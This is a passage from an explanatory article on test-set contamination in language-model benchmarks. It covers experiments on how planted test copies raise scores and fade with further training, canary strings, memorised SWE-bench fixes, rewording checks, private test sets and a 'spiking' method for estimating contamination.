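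Tests that require a written answer show a similar pattern. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Scores stayed close to those of a model trained without the test for up to ten copies, then jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero at every level of contamination they report. But these models were too small to solve competition problems by themselves, so the experiment cannot show how much a capable model would gain from having seen a similar problem.

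### How further training weakens the effect

Bordt and colleagues studied how the effect of contamination fades as the training data grows. They combined questions from seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, and removed near-duplicates. They inserted groups of these questions into the training data a set number of times and held back 10,000 others for comparison. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, called the Chinchilla-optimal amount after the DeepMind model that popularised it.

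| Model | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350M | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774M | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6B | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Planting four copies of each test question added 6 points to the smallest model's score and about 16 to the scores of the two largest. The researchers did not test single copies because earlier trials gave differences of only one or two points, within the margin of error.

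Training on more text reduced the gain from memorised questions. With twelve copies of each question, the 124M model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no measurable gain when it trained on 15 times that amount. In another run, all the copies appeared between the first and second Chinchilla amounts of training text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of new text, the model no longer did better even on questions with 144 copies. When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, some of the benefit remained, so the model needed new text to forget the questions completely.

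They also tested a larger model, adding four copies of each of four tests to the training data of a partly trained OLMo 1 7B. Accuracy on the tests rose by an average of 17 points. After another 25,000 batches, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, with no significant gain on the other two tests. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the main experiment and also found that the effect of contamination faded.

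Hubble's results fit this pattern, since a larger corpus dilutes a fixed number of copies. Hubble and Bordt's study also found similar gains under similar conditions. Hubble's 8B model trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, and 16 copies raised its accuracy by at most 21 points on MMLU, 17 on HellaSwag and 10 on PIQA. The 124M model in Bordt's study trained on 40 tokens per parameter and gained 18 points from 12 copies.

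Bordt and colleagues conclude that individual test questions quite likely don't matter in the data-heavy training of many recent models. This is more convincing for small models than for large ones. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8B model, 214 for the 70B and 37 for the 405B. If the effect depends on this ratio, a dozen copies of a question could still matter for the 405B model, though this extrapolates to a model with about 250 times as many parameters as the largest one Bordt's team trained from scratch.

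An estimate in the same paper also suggests that models forget early training text. Weight decay makes the direct effect of an early update fade at a rate that can be calculated from the training settings. By this estimate, OLMo 1 7B has probably forgotten text from the first 40% of its training, but Llama 3 405B only from the first 10%. These shares may be too low, because forgetting in the experiments was faster than the calculation predicts.

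The study covers only exact copies of test questions in the pretraining data. A question that leaks into mid-training or post-training is followed by much less training text, so the model is less likely to forget it.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique random identifier that the makers of a test put in its files. Developers can then keep the test out of their training data by deleting every document that contains the string. The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models.

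Several closed-data models have learned the canary string anyway. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a blog post, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, can reproduce it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has also produced it on request. GPT-4-base recalled large parts of the code for four of 19 tasks tested, including the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles.

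A model cannot guess a long random string, so if it reproduces the canary without a web search, the developer almost certainly left some documents containing the canary in the training data. Random strings are hard for models to learn, which suggests that the canary appeared there many times.

But reproducing the canary does not show that a model trained on the test questions. The canary also appears in discussions of canaries, and a developer could remove every document that matches a test question while leaving those discussions in. Even if the training data included the test files, the canary appears in many of them while a given question may appear in only one, so the model could reproduce the canary perfectly without being able to reproduce any of the questions. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4-base because it also reproduced task material.

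As with other text, a model's failure to reproduce the canary string is very weak evidence that the string was absent from its training data. Even a model that never trained on the string may have trained on the test questions, because people copy the questions into web pages without it, and a filter that searches for the string will miss those pages.

Recall of the answers is more direct evidence. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) chose three problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to fix real software bugs, because others had already reported signs that models had memorised them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had reportedly reproduced solutions, and Claude Opus 4.5 had cited related material in a code comment. A search for leaked questions could easily miss this, since the original fixes are in the projects' public code. Xu and colleagues found only one dirty SWE-bench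 question in 500 in each of the two crawls above.

### What an outside evaluator can do

Writing new questions after a model's training cutoff rules out exact copies in earlier data, but a new exam may still reuse an old problem or ask about a well-known text. Later training stages may also use data from after the stated cutoff. A new test is soon old enough that later models can train on it, as AIME 2024 shows. If a model scores lower on a new test than on an old one, the new test may just be harder.

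Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. *Agent2World* (2025) checked for this by comparing everything its search agent retrieved with the correct solutions, and found no shared run of ten tokens. An outsider could run the same check only if the service reveals what the model read.

Rewording or reformatting the questions can expose a model that has memorised their exact wording. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), researchers took a model that answers questions about images and trained it on the test itself. After three passes through the test, it scored 79.6% on the original questions and 44.8% on altered versions. Without this training, the model scored 52.1% and 56.4%.

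The contaminated model did worse on the altered questions than the clean model, so its lower score did not reflect its true ability. The WinoGrande twins had the same effect in Hubble. A large drop is a good warning sign of contamination, but an evaluator should not simply replace the original score with the lower one.

Some changes also make a test harder for all models, contaminated or not. In the same study, another published method of altering the questions lowered the clean model's score by 15.5 points. An evaluator with no clean model for comparison might have blamed contamination for the drop. Rewording can also miss contamination, because a capable model that trained on paraphrases may do well on both the original and reworded questions.

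Private test sets keep the questions off the web, but other researchers cannot check the questions for errors, so they have to trust whoever holds the test. Testing a model through a company's online service also sends that company the questions, and the tester cannot confirm that the company keeps them out of later training.

Private questions can also resemble public ones. One test in Hubble, ELLie, has groups of questions that share a first sentence. The standard models scored close to zero on it, but models trained on some of its questions scored over 50% even on the questions that weren't planted in their training data. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all of the common tests they examined. After they filtered these out, a heavily contaminated model scored about the same on held-back questions as a clean one (42.2% against 41.9%). A private set needs the same filtering against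 public questions.

An evaluator who can see a model's probabilities might instead try to detect and exclude the memorised questions. One published method picks a cut-off by looking for the questions that seem to raise the score most. Wei, Li and colleagues tried a version of it and found that it often labelled about 60% of questions as contaminated when only 30% were. On PIQA with one copy, it increased the error from 0.9 to 9.5 points.

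They propose "spiking", in which developers plant a few test questions in the training data a known number of times. The planted questions show what the model's probabilities look like for memorised text, so an evaluator can use them to set the cut-off. Ten questions were enough to set up a simple version. Their best version also used another model to predict which contaminated questions the tested model would have got right without having seen them, and cut the error on heavily contaminated MMLU questions from 13.1 points to 1.8. An outsider can apply this to a closed-data model only if its developer planted such questions before training and identifies them.
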